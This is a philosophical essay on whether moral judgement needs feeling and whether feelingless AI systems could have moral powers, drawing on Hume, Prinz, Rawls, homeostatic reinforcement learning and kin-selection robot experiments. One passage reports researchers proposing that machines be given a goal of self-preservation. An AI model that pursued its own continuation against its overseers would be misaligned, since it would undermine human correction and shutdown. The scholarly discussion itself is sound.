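The amoralist challenges premise 1. Suppose a man steals the money from a charity box. He agrees that this is wrong and can explain why, and he isn't joking or confused, but his judgement makes no difference to what he wants. If such a man is possible, someone can make a moral judgement without being moved by it. R. M. Hare suggested that people like this use "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. That fits a thief who repeats what he has heard better than one who works out for himself that some widely accepted practice is wrong and carries on with it. Michael Smith compared the amoralist to a person blind from birth who names colours reliably with the help of a device. We may well doubt that she has fully mastered colour words,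 so the thief's reliable use of "wrong" doesn't prove that he has mastered moral ones.

Hume's evidence is compatible with the existence of amoralists, since he observes only that duty "often" governs people. But that observation suggests only that people who act on their moral judgements are moved by something besides reason. This could be a separate concern that accompanies the judgement in most people and is missing in amoralists.

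Kantians deny premise 2. In an example from Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a man who needs money considers borrowing it by falsely promising to repay it. He asks whether everyone could act on that policy and sees that they could not, because nobody would believe such promises. Kant thinks that seeing this can stop him, whatever else he wants. Kant mentions a feeling, respect for the moral law, but he holds that reason produces it. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he says that a being free of all sensibility would not have this respect, because it would have no inclinations to obstruct reason.

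Thomas Nagel defended a similar position in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), starting from prudence. Someone who will be cold tonight has a reason to pack a coat this morning, even if the morning is hot and he feels no wish for one. If he packs it, we can say that he wanted to, but he may have wanted to only because he saw the reason. Nagel thought that other people's needs could move us in the same way. A follower of Hume will reply that the man must already have cared about his future comfort. Perhaps he did, but packing the coat doesn't show it. Christine Korsgaard argued in 1986 that Hume doesn't do enough to support premise 2. He assumes that reason only finds facts and means, which already implies that it can't assess ends.

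Even if Hume is right about both premises, his argument may not show that moral judgement requires feeling. He recognised "calm" passions, such as kindness to children and the general appetite for good, which are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". A father who gets up at three in the morning to feed his baby may notice no tenderness, but his kindness still gets him out of bed. Hume thought people mistake these passions for reason because neither disturbs the mind. He probably believed that a calm passion is still faintly felt, but premises 1 to 3 concern only what gets people to act, not how it feels. An entirely unfelt desire could also get people to act, as in the drug users who pressed one button more while believing they had no preference. Premise 4 leaves out this possibility, so the argument shows at most that moral judgement requires wanting.

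### The argument from constitution

Jesse Prinz (2015), in *Empirical resolutions to metaethical debates*, claims that an emotion is part of a moral judgement, much as a predicate is part of a sentence. On this view, when someone remembers hurting a friend and feels guilty, his guilt about the event is his judgement that it was wrong. When he isn't thinking about it, he still holds the underlying value as a disposition to feel guilt when he harms people and anger when others do. Prinz calls this disposition a sentiment. In *Against Empathy*, he attributes the same kind of view to Hume.

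Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, summarises the argument that moral judgements consist in emotional responses because emotions are both necessary and sufficient for them. Prinz supports each half of this argument with experiments. Brain scans show more activity in areas linked to emotion when people make moral decisions than when they make other decisions. He admits that this is only a correlation. Moral emotions might follow a verdict reached by reasoning, just as a smoker might reason his way to the belief that cigarettes are dangerous and then become anxious. So he also cites experiments that induce emotions first. In one, which he ran with Kendall Eskine and Natalie Kacinik, people who had drunk something bitter made harsher moral judgements. That result now looks fragile, because when Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the experiment at several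 laboratories in 2020, they mostly found smaller effects that they could not distinguish from zero.

To argue that moral judgement requires emotion, Prinz relies partly on patients with reduced emotions and partly on how people attribute moral views. He told a small group of students about Frank, who insists that smoking marijuana is wrong but feels no anger when his friends smoke it and no shame when he does. Nearly 90% thought that Frank really found it acceptable. When Prinz reversed the story, so that Fred said he approved of smoking marijuana but felt disgust and shame about it, 68% thought that Fred really found it wrong. Prinz acknowledges that this evidence has limits, including that emotions might be good evidence of a moral judgement without being part of it, just as a packed suitcase is good evidence of an intention to travel but isn't part of the intention.

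Jones (2006) rejects the claim that an emotion is sufficient for moral judgement. Psychologists have used hypnosis to make people feel disgust at an arbitrary word, and found that they then judged acts more harshly when the description contained that word. Jones argues that we can credit these people with moral concepts only if we suppose that they would withdraw the judgement on learning that hypnosis fully explained it, because genuine moral judgements must respond to reasons. Someone who learned about the hypnosis but still insisted that the act was wrong, with only disgust to support the claim, would be blaming the act for a feeling that the hypnosis caused.

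The more serious objection to the necessity claim is that people seem to make moral judgements calmly. Ramirez points out that a person can judge that someone has wronged him without feeling angry, either then or later. A magistrate hearing her fortieth case of benefit fraud that week may judge that the fraud was wrong while feeling only tired. People also reach some moral judgements by inference. An accountant reading the rules of a pension fund might work out that one clause breaks a promise to part-time staff, and conclude that it is unjust before she has any reaction to it.

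Prinz can say that the magistrate has a sentiment, since she would feel something if she were less tired or the case were worse. But on his account the sentiment is a standing value, and the judgement is the emotion that occurs when that value becomes active. He would have to say either that she isn't judging, which is hard to believe of a magistrate, or that a disposition to feel is enough for judgement. He has an easier answer for the accountant, because he accepts that people use reasoning to extend basic values to new cases. Her basic value, that people should keep promises, might be emotional even if her conclusion about the clause is not. Feeling would then be a developmental prerequisite for her judgement but not part of it.

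Peter Geach raised a logical difficulty that also applies to the view that judging something wrong consists of disapproving of it. Someone can say "if lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong" without disapproving of anything, since he may doubt that lying is wrong. If he later decides that it is, the conclusion about the brother follows. For the inference to work, "wrong" must mean the same thing in both places, yet he need not feel any disapproval when he uses the word in the conditional. Prinz mentions Hume's view that the idea of badness is a stored copy of a past feeling of disapproval. People might reason with the copy when the feeling is absent. That would solve the problem, but it would mean admitting that someone can think something is wrong without feeling disapproval at the time.

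Prinz responds to such cases by asking what a person is thinking when she says dispassionately that killing the innocent is bad. She might be thinking that nobody could will such killing as a universal law, but one can think that and still wonder whether one is judging the killing to be bad, whereas nobody who is outraged at a killing wonders whether he is condemning it. The challenge is fair, but it does not show that a good answer is impossible. Prinz also says that if dispassionate judgements exist, it may be best to treat them as different in kind from ordinary ones, and that sentimentalists can settle for explaining the ordinary ones. That is a sensible approach to human psychology, but applying it to machines concedes a lot. A machine's verdicts would be out of the ordinary in any case, and someone would still have to explain why unfelt verdicts were not moral judgements.

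Prinz argues that moral judgement is made of emotions such as anger, disgust and guilt, and that empathy is neither a component nor a necessary cause of it. If he is right, a robot with the kind of empathy that roboticists such as Asada hope to build, which winced at other people's injuries, would still lack the emotions that moral judgement requires.

Jones thinks that neosentimentalism fits the evidence at least as well as Prinz's theory does. On that view, to judge an act wrong is to judge that some emotion, such as anger, would be an appropriate response to it. A tired magistrate can make that judgement without being angry. But she presumably knows what anger is like, and a being that had never felt anything might not understand what it was calling appropriate.

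### The argument from understanding

One can set out the claim that feeling is an epistemic prerequisite, needed to understand what moral words are about, as an argument.

1. To grasp why suffering is bad, one must know what suffering is like.
2. Only a being that has felt something bad knows what suffering is like.
3. So a being that has never felt anything bad cannot grasp why suffering is bad.

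Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary supports premise 2. Mary is a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Jackson concluded that there are facts beyond the physical ones, though he later changed his mind. Daniel Ince-Cushman has adapted the story to machines with MaryBot, which has taken in every textbook on neuroscience and consciousness but has no experiences. It can describe what happens in the brain during pain and may be able to predict how a person in pain will behave. A defender of the argument would say that MaryBot can learn that people prefer happiness to suffering, but only as it might learn that they prefer red to green, because nothing it knows explains why the first preference deserves more attention.

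In the best-known reply to Jackson, Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that Mary learns no new fact when she sees red, but gains the ability to recognise it by sight, remember it and imagine it. If this is also true of pain, MaryBot may know every fact about suffering, including whatever makes it bad, and lack only the ability to imagine it. That could still affect its judgements. A nurse who can't imagine pain might overlook a patient's need for morphine because nothing brings it vividly to mind. A good checklist could make up for this, but not for a failure to understand why pain matters.

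Even if the ability reply fails and Mary does learn a fact, Premise 1 is still doubtful. People in pain usually want it to stop, for no further reason, and will give up a great deal to end it. On some theories of welfare, this is what makes pain bad, and MaryBot can know all about it. On the view that pain is bad simply because of how it feels, these desires are secondary, and MaryBot has missed the main reason pain is bad. A philosophical Vulcan, who is conscious but never feels good or bad, would have missed it too.

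However, much of morality isn't about suffering. For example, counting one person's vote twice is unfair, and MaryBot could understand why from the purpose of voting, without knowing what it is like to lose an election. The argument would limit moral knowledge in general only if every moral reason derived from how experiences feel, as hedonists believe. Anyone who rejects hedonism can accept that MaryBot doesn't know what pain is like and conclude only that its grasp of cruelty is incomplete.

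Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, thinks a machine could manage without any of this. In his essay *Nonsentient Optimizers*, he argues that people who believe an AI needs empathy have misunderstood utility functions and cannot conceive of an intelligence that works differently from a human mind. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an optimiser picks the action with the highest expected number. The function can assign a low number to a child burning her hand without the machine feeling pain. This is a good answer to someone who thinks a machine must feel to protect children. Critics worry that such a machine would go wrong in situations its designers had not foreseen, because it would have no understanding of suffering to fall back on. They may be right about a badly specified function, but human feelings also mislead people in unfamiliar situations.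 However, an optimiser that reliably protects children need not judge anything to be morally wrong, so its success would not show that moral intuitions can exist without feeling.

### The case for moral powers without feeling

Besides answering arguments that moral judgement requires feeling, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether an AI system with no experience of any kind could do what Rawls expects of a citizen. Rawls's first moral power, the capacity for a sense of justice, has three parts: understanding principles of justice, applying them, and having an effective desire to act from them. The first two look like ordinary cognitive skills. Rawls expects children to learn the relevant ideas at school, and a citizen applies them when she works out, for example, whether a proposed law would take away some group's basic liberties.

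The desire is the hard part, because Rawls wants citizens to act from the principles and not merely in accordance with them. That sounds like a demand about what goes on inside a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar trace it to his worry about unreliable citizens, who obey the principles only while it suits them and will defect once they have the power. A system that kept to the principles in every political situation, even when it would gain by breaking them, would give Rawls the reliability he wanted without feeling any devotion to justice.

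They give two answers to the objection that an unfeeling being cannot desire anything. The first is that philosophers disagree about whether desire involves a disposition to feel pleasure or only a disposition to act. Rawls designed his conception of the person for citizens who disagree about such matters, so it cannot require a disposition to feel pleasure. They admit that this would be "too cute by half" as a complete answer, and it doesn't help someone who wants to know which theory of desire is true. The second answer is that a reliable disposition can fill the role Rawls needs desire to fill. This answer is better because it doesn't depend on Rawls's neutrality about what desire is.

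It may still be too broad. The mechanisms they list include training, written constitutions, and software that monitors the system and intercepts forbidden actions. But a shoplifter whose minder always stops him is not acting from a sense of justice. Training that shapes how the system weighs its options seems more promising than a filter on its output.

The second moral power is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give the example of an artist devoted to her work who does not care whether it makes her happy. If her conception of the good need not mention feelings, a system without feelings could also have a conception of the good, perhaps centred on scientific research. Rawls also mentions attachments and affections. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a firm disposition to give weight to other people's flourishing, for its own sake,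 could play the part that affection plays in humans.

A critic might object that nothing such a system achieved could be good for it, because it would feel nothing about any of it. One reply is that a goal can suit an agent by fitting its other values and projects, even if it stirs no feeling. Another is that this objection usually serves to stop philosophers from telling people what is good for them, so it would be odd to use it to overrule a system that can say what it values and revise those values. The second reply assumes that the system has a point of view for others to respect, which is close to what the critic doubts.

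They also ask what experience would add, as a challenge to anyone who thinks real understanding requires it. They think experience would add nothing of note to cooperation if an unfeeling citizen can justify its proposals and keep fair terms with others. This is plausible for cooperation, but defenders of the argument from understanding claimed that MaryBot would not see what is bad about torture, and it could fail to see that while keeping every agreement it made.

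Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think current language models are considerably skilled at moral reasoning but lack the two powers. They doubt that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, could ever have the powers on its own, and they think that adding today's memory and planning software is not enough. A person exercises the powers over a whole life, so a system would need lasting commitments to have them.

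A small child who recoils when one toddler bites another has an intuition but no principles to apply. A system with both powers might have only the principles, though it could presumably learn to answer immediately. The remaining disagreement would then be about whether an immediate verdict made without feeling counts as an intuition.

One of the authors' arguments about personhood bears on that disagreement. They imagine that engineers upgrade an unfeeling system that has both powers, making it about as sentient as a shrimp but changing nothing else. They find it absurd that so small a change could turn the system from a thing into a person. It seems equally odd that a faint, unrelated feeling of warmth could turn its verdicts on torture into intuitions. A sentimentalist can agree and reply that the feeling has to be about the torture. But then the sensations that the staged argument starts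 with are not enough, because a creature can feel warmth and pain all its life without feeling anything about what one stranger does to another.

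## How a system could come to treat energy as good

A kettle needs electricity to boil water, but it is no worse off unplugged. It can sit on a shelf for a year and then work as well as ever. A rat is worse off without food, because its body breaks down for lack of fuel, and past a certain point food will not save it. The rat needs energy to stay alive, so energy is good for it in a way that it isn't for the kettle, which needs energy only to do a job for someone else.

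The staged argument requires more than this, because its system has to treat energy as good, so the need has to affect what the system does. Something can be good for a creature that doesn't pursue it, as vitamin C was for sailors who had no idea why they had scurvy. The best-developed account of how a need comes to guide behaviour is from computational neuroscience, and it doesn't mention sensation.

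### Reward as a fall in need

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in standard models the designer decides beforehand what earns a reward. If the designer gives one point for each food pellet, the fiftieth pellet is worth as much as the first. But rats will work harder for a pellet when they are hungry.

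In 2011, Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, proposed calculating the reward from the animal's internal state. They were formalising an older theory, associated with the psychologist Clark Hull, on which animals learn to do whatever reduces their bodily needs. Each internal variable, such as energy or temperature, has a set point. The drive, D, measures how far the internal state is from its set point, and the reward for an event is the resulting fall in D:

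D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Here H is the internal state, hᵢ is the current level of one variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and K is the change that a meal or an injury causes. The exponents n and m determine the shape of D.

Suppose only energy matters, its set point is 10, and D is the squared distance from the set point. A meal adds 2 units of energy.

| Energy before | D before | Energy after | D after | Reward |
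|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is good for a hungry system, worthless to one that is nearly full and bad for one that is full, without any separate rule about hunger. The harm from an injury also depends on the system's energy level. An injury that takes away 2 units has a reward of −4 at level 10, but −20 at level 6, where the system has less to spare. The system also has a reason to avoid risk. At level 6, a guaranteed meal of 2 units gives a reward of 12, while a coin toss between nothing and 4 units gives either 0 or 16, an average of 8.

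When a system has more than one need, they can compete. If n is 4 and m is 2, the formula still gives the squared distance when energy is the only variable. But if the system at level 6 is also 4 units short of water, the reward for the same meal is about 6 instead of 12. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which thirst weakened animals' responses for food, and hunger weakened their sexual behaviour.

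Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proved that a system that maximises this reward over time also minimises its deviations from the set point, provided that it discounts the future. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, the total reward over an endless run is the starting drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of all later drives. The system can't change its starting drive, so it can raise the total only by keeping later drives low. Without discounting, a system that drops from level 10 to level 2 and then recovers loses 64 and regains 64, so it gets the same total reward as one that stayed at 10. If the recovery comes one step later and counts for only 90% as much, the system has a net loss of 6.4.

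A learner of this kind can also act before anything is wrong. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals that received daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal but no alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had prepared for the cold. Simulated agents learned the same response, because warming up in advance kept them closer to the set point overall.

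What a system treats as good can still differ from what is good for it. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but ignored one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste to estimate how much a food or drink will reduce the drive, and that this estimate determines the reward. This would also explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories. To model overeating, they added a bonus to the reward for very tasty food. With a bonus of 5, the meal in the table would earn 1 at level 10 instead of −4, so the system would keep eating even though it was full.

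### Four systems compared

A thermostat has a set point and responds when the room is too cold, so it is easy to write down a D for it. But Keramati and Gutkin note that one can describe any system that settles into a stable state as having a set point and a drive. For a marble in a bowl, the drive is its height above the bottom. Finding a D that a system reduces is therefore very weak evidence that the system values anything. The room's temperature also isn't a condition of the thermostat itself, which works equally well at 12 degrees and at 20.

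A swimming bacterium moves in a straight line, tumbles at random, and sets off in a new direction. When the sugar concentration has been rising over the last few seconds, it tumbles less often, so it drifts towards the sugar. Sugar is good for the bacterium, which burns it for fuel and builds its own parts from it. However, the microbiologist Julius Adler found in the 1960s that bacteria also swim towards some chemicals they can't use. Tumbling less often is barely a choice, and if the bacterium treats sugar as good, it does so only in a very weak sense.

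Most robots that seek their chargers follow a rule, such as returning when the battery falls below 20%. A robot that learned from a drive could do better, for example by setting off earlier when the charger was far away or resting first if its motors were hot. Yoshida and colleagues report that homeostatic learning works on real robots. Such a robot would treat energy as good by any reasonable behavioural standard. But if an empty battery does the robot no harm, energy is good for it only in the sense that it needs energy to run, and the real loss falls on its owner.

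A program that earns a point for each pellet in a computer game is even further from having a need. It learns and chooses, and on Schroeder's theory of desire it might want pellets. But the pellets don't benefit it, and if its programmer changed the game to subtract a point for each pellet, it would learn to avoid them.

Simulated homeostatic agents have a similar problem. In one of the worlds in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), an agent's energy falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 when it eats, and the run ends if the level leaves the range from −1 to 1. The paper says that such variables are not arbitrary, because the agent's viability depends on them. But the programmers chose that range as well. They could have put the set point at the edge of the range, and the agent would have learned to keep its energy near the level that ends the run.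 A rat did not choose its set points either, so a goal that came from outside doesn't disqualify the program. The difference is that a badly wrong set point would kill a rat regardless of any rule someone had written.

These cases suggest how valuing differs from regulating. A system can regulate a variable with a single fixed response, but valuing, even in the basic sense, shows in choices between options. We can test for it by checking whether a system will give up some of one good for another, whether a thing's worth to it varies with the system's needs, and whether it comes to pursue the means as well as the end. The homeostatic learner does all three, and the thermostat does none. The pellet program meets part of the test, but its pellets are worth the same to it however many it has eaten. The test does not require feeling, and it does not check whether the things a system values are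 good for it.

### Bodies that can fail

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio think that machines lack feelings partly because they have nothing to lose. As long as people keep a robot in working order, it has no use for signals that something needs repair. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they say that an intelligent machine should have a goal of its own, self-preservation. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes how this might work. Engineers would build a robot from soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut through its skin would threaten what was underneath and the robot could detect the threat. The robot would then relate what was happening around it to its own condition and perhaps invent ways of protecting itself.

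Man and Damasio are careful about what would result. They predict machines with "equivalents to feeling", which might be less than feeling.

A later experiment made a neural network slightly vulnerable. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise its learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, the network accepted or rejected a digit's effect after simulating how accurately it would classify recent images at the new rate and at the old one. Misreading a digit could therefore make it worse at reading later digits.

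The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of randomly chosen pairs of digits. When they did this every 100 images, the accuracy of a network with a constant learning rate fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept improving. With no swaps, the vulnerable network did slightly worse than the constant-rate network.

Man and colleagues criticise earlier "homeostatic" machines for keeping arbitrary numbers within a range chosen by designers, even though this had no effect on how well the machines worked. Their own network avoids that fault, but the programmers still supplied the rule that the network should accept a digit only if doing so would improve its accuracy. A comparison network, whose learning rate changed at random, shows why the rule matters. The changes often ruined its performance too, but nothing in it favoured one rate over another. Vulnerability can give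 a system something to lose, but the system still needs a way to evaluate what happens to it.

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave vulnerability a larger role in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, a living thing must constantly exchange matter with its surroundings to continue existing. Jonas thought that organisms were concerned with their own continuation because this exchange could always fail, and that only a being that can perish has a stake in anything. In animals that have to move to find food, desire spans the time between needing food and getting it. Hverven (2021) explains that this reading of metabolism became a central source for enactivism, which looks for the origins of mind in how organisms keep themselves alive.

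Many enactivists start from autopoiesis, the process by which a living cell continually produces the parts that produce it. A cell either keeps this up or dies, so autopoiesis alone doesn't explain how one living state could be better for it than another. Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* adds adaptivity, an organism's capacity to regulate itself with respect to the conditions it needs to stay viable. An adaptive cell can respond to a shortage before it becomes fatal. Adaptivity is close to what D measures, except that a cell's limits come from its chemistry rather than from stipulation.

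Jonas's claim is plausible for simple organisms but doubtful as a general principle. A candle flame can go out, and it keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, yet it seems to have no stake in the wax. A toothache would matter to an immortal person who could still feel pain, even though nothing threatened her existence. So the capacity to perish doesn't seem sufficient for having a stake, or necessary once a being can feel. Another criticism is that Jonas projects human inwardness onto metabolism. *Encounter and Otherness* considers this partly misguided but useful in exposing ambiguities in his interpretation. The criticism is strongest where Jonas infers that an organism cares from the fact that it can fail.

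### What sensation would add

Homeostatic learning gives a system functional valence, but no equation in the theory includes a term for experience. Some descriptions obscure this. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) explains drive reduction by saying that an animal further from its set point is in a more "negative affective state". That may be true of animals, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics. Nor is it obvious which number would correspond to the feeling. When the system in the table eats at level 6, the reward is 12, but it is still hungry, with a drive of 4. The moment would be pleasant if the feeling corresponded to the reward, but unpleasant if it corresponded to the drive.

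A defender of premise 2 therefore faces the same choice about the homeostatic learner as about the Roomba, but it is harder to deny that the learner treats energy as good. Adding a feeling may not be enough either, since patients with pain asymbolia may feel pain and still not treat damage as bad.

The best reply is that sensation is not missing. On this view, feeling is the regulation of a vulnerable body, not something extra that accompanies it, just as heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules. A machine that really regulated such a body would therefore have feelings, and the objection to premise 2 would fail.

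In this simple form, the reply counts too much as feeling. The human body constantly regulates its blood pressure and blood acidity, yet people can have dangerously high blood pressure for years without feeling it. Damasio himself rejects so simple a view, saying in Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026) that bacteria regulate themselves but do not feel, because only an organism with a nervous system can represent the state of its own body. He cites patients who lost consciousness completely after damage to the brainstem, which receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut. This is evidence that human consciousness requires the brainstem. But the brainstem also keeps the rest of the brain awake, so these cases don't show that feeling consists in representing the body.

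A better version of the reply would begin with the needs that people do feel. The body corrects its blood acidity largely by itself, but a thirsty person has to find water, and may have to decide whether to finish a job first. Perhaps feeling is representing bodily needs in a form that lets the whole system weigh them when it chooses. The blog SelfAwarePatterns suggested something similar when a reader mentioned devices that switch to power saving when the battery is low. It called that a reflex, but allowed that we might be able to say the device felt its low battery if the battery level entered into its predictions. Another reader objected that programmers know only how to make a robot behave as if it felt.

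Damasio might accept a machine of this kind, with reservations. He allows that a vulnerable AI could become conscious, but not in the way people are, because a robot that someone can switch off and on again doesn't grow, age and die as a body does. A defender who goes further and identifies feeling with weighing bodily needs can keep premise 2, but then a robot that learned to protect its battery and motors could easily meet the feeling requirement. A defender who finds that absurd must say what else feeling involves. Either way, D covers only the system's own condition. A neighbour could starve beside the system without changing D, unless the system's drive came to include the neighbour's.

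## How concern for others could arise: reciprocity and aversion to harming kin

A homeostatic learner whose drive covers only its own energy may still feed a hungry neighbour if the neighbour is likely to feed it later. Premise 3 of the staged argument, that a system comes to value reciprocity, starts from this possibility. The biologist Robert Trivers explored it in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), using the example of a drowning man. Suppose the man has a one in two chance of dying if nobody helps, and a stranger who jumps in has a one in twenty chance of drowning along with him. If the two never meet again, the stranger gains nothing by taking the risk. But if the stranger will one day be drowning and the man will rescue him in turn, each replaces a one in two chance of dying with a chance of about one in ten. Natural selection can then favour rescuing people, as long as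 those who accept a rescue but never attempt one tend to miss out on later help.

### Returning favours

Suppose that helping costs the helper 1 and gives the recipient 3. Two individuals meet, each decides whether to help the other, and after every meeting there is a fixed chance, p, that they will meet again. If both always help, each gains 2 per meeting, or 2/(1 − p) on average over the whole relationship. Now suppose one of them never helps, and the other stops helping after the first meeting. The cheat gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. With cost c and benefit b, helping pays better than cheating if

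(b − c)/(1 − p) > b, which simplifies to p > c/b.

In this example, the threshold is a one-third chance of meeting again. If the chance is one half, a steady helper gets 4 and a cheat gets 3. If it is one quarter, the helper gets about 2.7, which is less than the cheat's 3.

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to enter computer programs in a tournament of repeated meetings like these. At each move a program could cooperate or defect. Two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and when only one program defected, it got 5 and its partner got nothing. Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the 14 entries, and it won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, many from people who had studied the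 first, and tit for tat won again. It can never outscore the program it is playing against, but it got enough partners to cooperate that its total was the highest. Its weakness is that if two copies play each other and one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern.

The tit-for-tat strategy stores only its partner's last move and has no sensations or internal needs. A system can therefore reciprocate without feeling anything, so returning favours is not by itself evidence of feeling.

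In premise 3, however, the system *values* reciprocity, which is more than practising it. A shopkeeper may give correct change only because he wants his customers to come back. If he valued fair dealing for its own sake, he would also give correct change to a tourist on her way to the airport, when p is zero and he gains nothing by being honest. Tit for tat would also return a favour at the last meeting, but only because the program does not represent which meeting is the last. There would be better evidence that a system valued reciprocity if it could tell there would be no further meetings, had learned to exploit such situations elsewhere, and still returned favours.

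Trivers thought that human emotions evolved partly to manage these exchanges. Gratitude moves people to return a favour, guilt moves them to make up for cheating, and anger at cheats makes cheating less worthwhile. On this account a grateful person doesn't estimate p, which may be why people return favours to strangers they will never see again. This plausibly explains why humans have feelings about fairness, but it doesn't show that reciprocity requires feelings, because one line of code produces it in the tournament.

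Reciprocity may also be less common than the formula suggests. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* began with populations of 100 simulated robots that could not remember what their partners had done, and so could not repay help. In ten runs of 500 generations each, robots that worked with random partners evolved to forage efficiently but hardly ever helped. They actively avoided helping, so they helped less often than they would have by accident. When each robot worked with a clone of itself, helping rose to a high rate. Since these robots could not repay help either, helping between clones must have evolved for some other reason.

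### Why relatives are different

The biologist W. D. Hamilton supplied that reason in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help others can spread at the helper's expense if the animals that benefit tend to carry the same gene. According to Hamilton's rule, this happens when

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the two share a given gene because they inherited it from a recent common ancestor. It is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for cousins. At a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, helping a sibling counts for 1.5, which is more than the cost, so the helpful gene spreads. Helping a cousin counts for 0.375, so it does not. A cousin would have to gain more than 8 for the same sacrifice to be worthwhile.

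Hamilton's rule also applies to harm. Suppose an animal can gain 1 by snatching food that its owner would lose 3 without. If the owner is a sibling, the loss weighted by relatedness is 1.5, which exceeds the gain, so selection favours restraint. If the owner is a cousin, selection favours snatching. Restraint towards siblings is the behaviour that premise 4 describes, and it can evolve between animals that have never exchanged a favour. Kinship and reciprocity can still work together. Hamilton's rule requires r to exceed c/b, which is the reciprocity condition with relatedness in place of the chance of meeting again. Cousins' relatedness of 0.125 is well below the one third required here, but cousins who live side by side may be almost certain to meet again, so reciprocity could still favour restraint.

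Biologists can rarely measure b and c in the wild. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, noted that few tests of the rule existed and that hardly any involved vertebrates that help raise others' young. In their long-term study, birds that helped feed other birds' chicks had a lower chance of survival, so c was above zero.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided the problem by evolving simulated robots, for which they could set both numbers. Eight small wheeled robots searched an arena for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item either kept it, for a reward of c, or shared it, in which case it got nothing and the other seven split a reward of b. One output of each robot's neural network determined whether it shared,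 and 33 genes set the strengths of the network's connections. The genes were random at first, and robots with larger rewards were more likely to pass on their genes.

The researchers varied relatedness by changing the proportion of clones in each group, from eight identical robots (r = 1) to eight random ones (r = 0). They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), and evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations. In every case, sharing took over when r was greater than c/b and stayed rare when r was smaller. When r equalled c/b, robots shared about half their food on average, and populations diverged because selection favoured neither sharing nor withholding food.

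Such close agreement is impressive because many mutations had large effects or changed several behaviours at once, and the usual derivations of the rule assume that they don't. But the researchers had also simplified the calculation by making rewards add up, so the value of one robot's sharing never depended on whether the others shared. In nature the effects of different individuals' actions often interact, which is one reason b and c are so hard to measure there.

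The robots had no aversion to harming their kin. They all looked alike and could not recognise a clone, so they shared with the whole group or with nobody, and none of their 33 numbers represented a relative or harm. Hamilton's rule explains why a disposition spreads, but not what produces it in an individual. A mother rat's disposition may come from feeling drawn to her pups, while the robot's came from the level of one output.

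An animal can't detect its neighbour's genes directly, so selection has to work through some cue that usually goes with kinship, such as having shared a nest. A disposition that depends on such a cue will sometimes extend to unrelated animals. Reed warblers, for example, feed cuckoo chicks that hatch in their nests. Something similar might explain some human kindness to outsiders, but not all of it. Silk and House (2011) point out in *Evolutionary Foundations of Human Prosocial Sentiments* that people cooperate well beyond close kin and partners who repay them, while altruism in other primates is much more limited.

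### Animals that avoid hurting each other

Experiments on aversion to harm test something closer to premise 4 than food sharing. In 1964 the psychiatrist Jules Masserman and his colleagues reported an experiment in which rhesus monkeys could get food only by pulling chains, one of which also gave an electric shock to another monkey in plain view. Ten of the 15 monkeys came to prefer the harmless chain, although it brought them half as much food. Two others stopped pulling either chain, one for five days and the other for twelve. According to *The Evolution of Morality*, a teaching page, monkeys were more likely to go hungry if they had experienced shocks themselves, and they did not favour higher-ranking companions.

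A monkey might behave like this without any concern for its companion. It may simply find the sight and sound of another monkey in pain unpleasant, and avoid the chain as it would avoid one that set off a siren.

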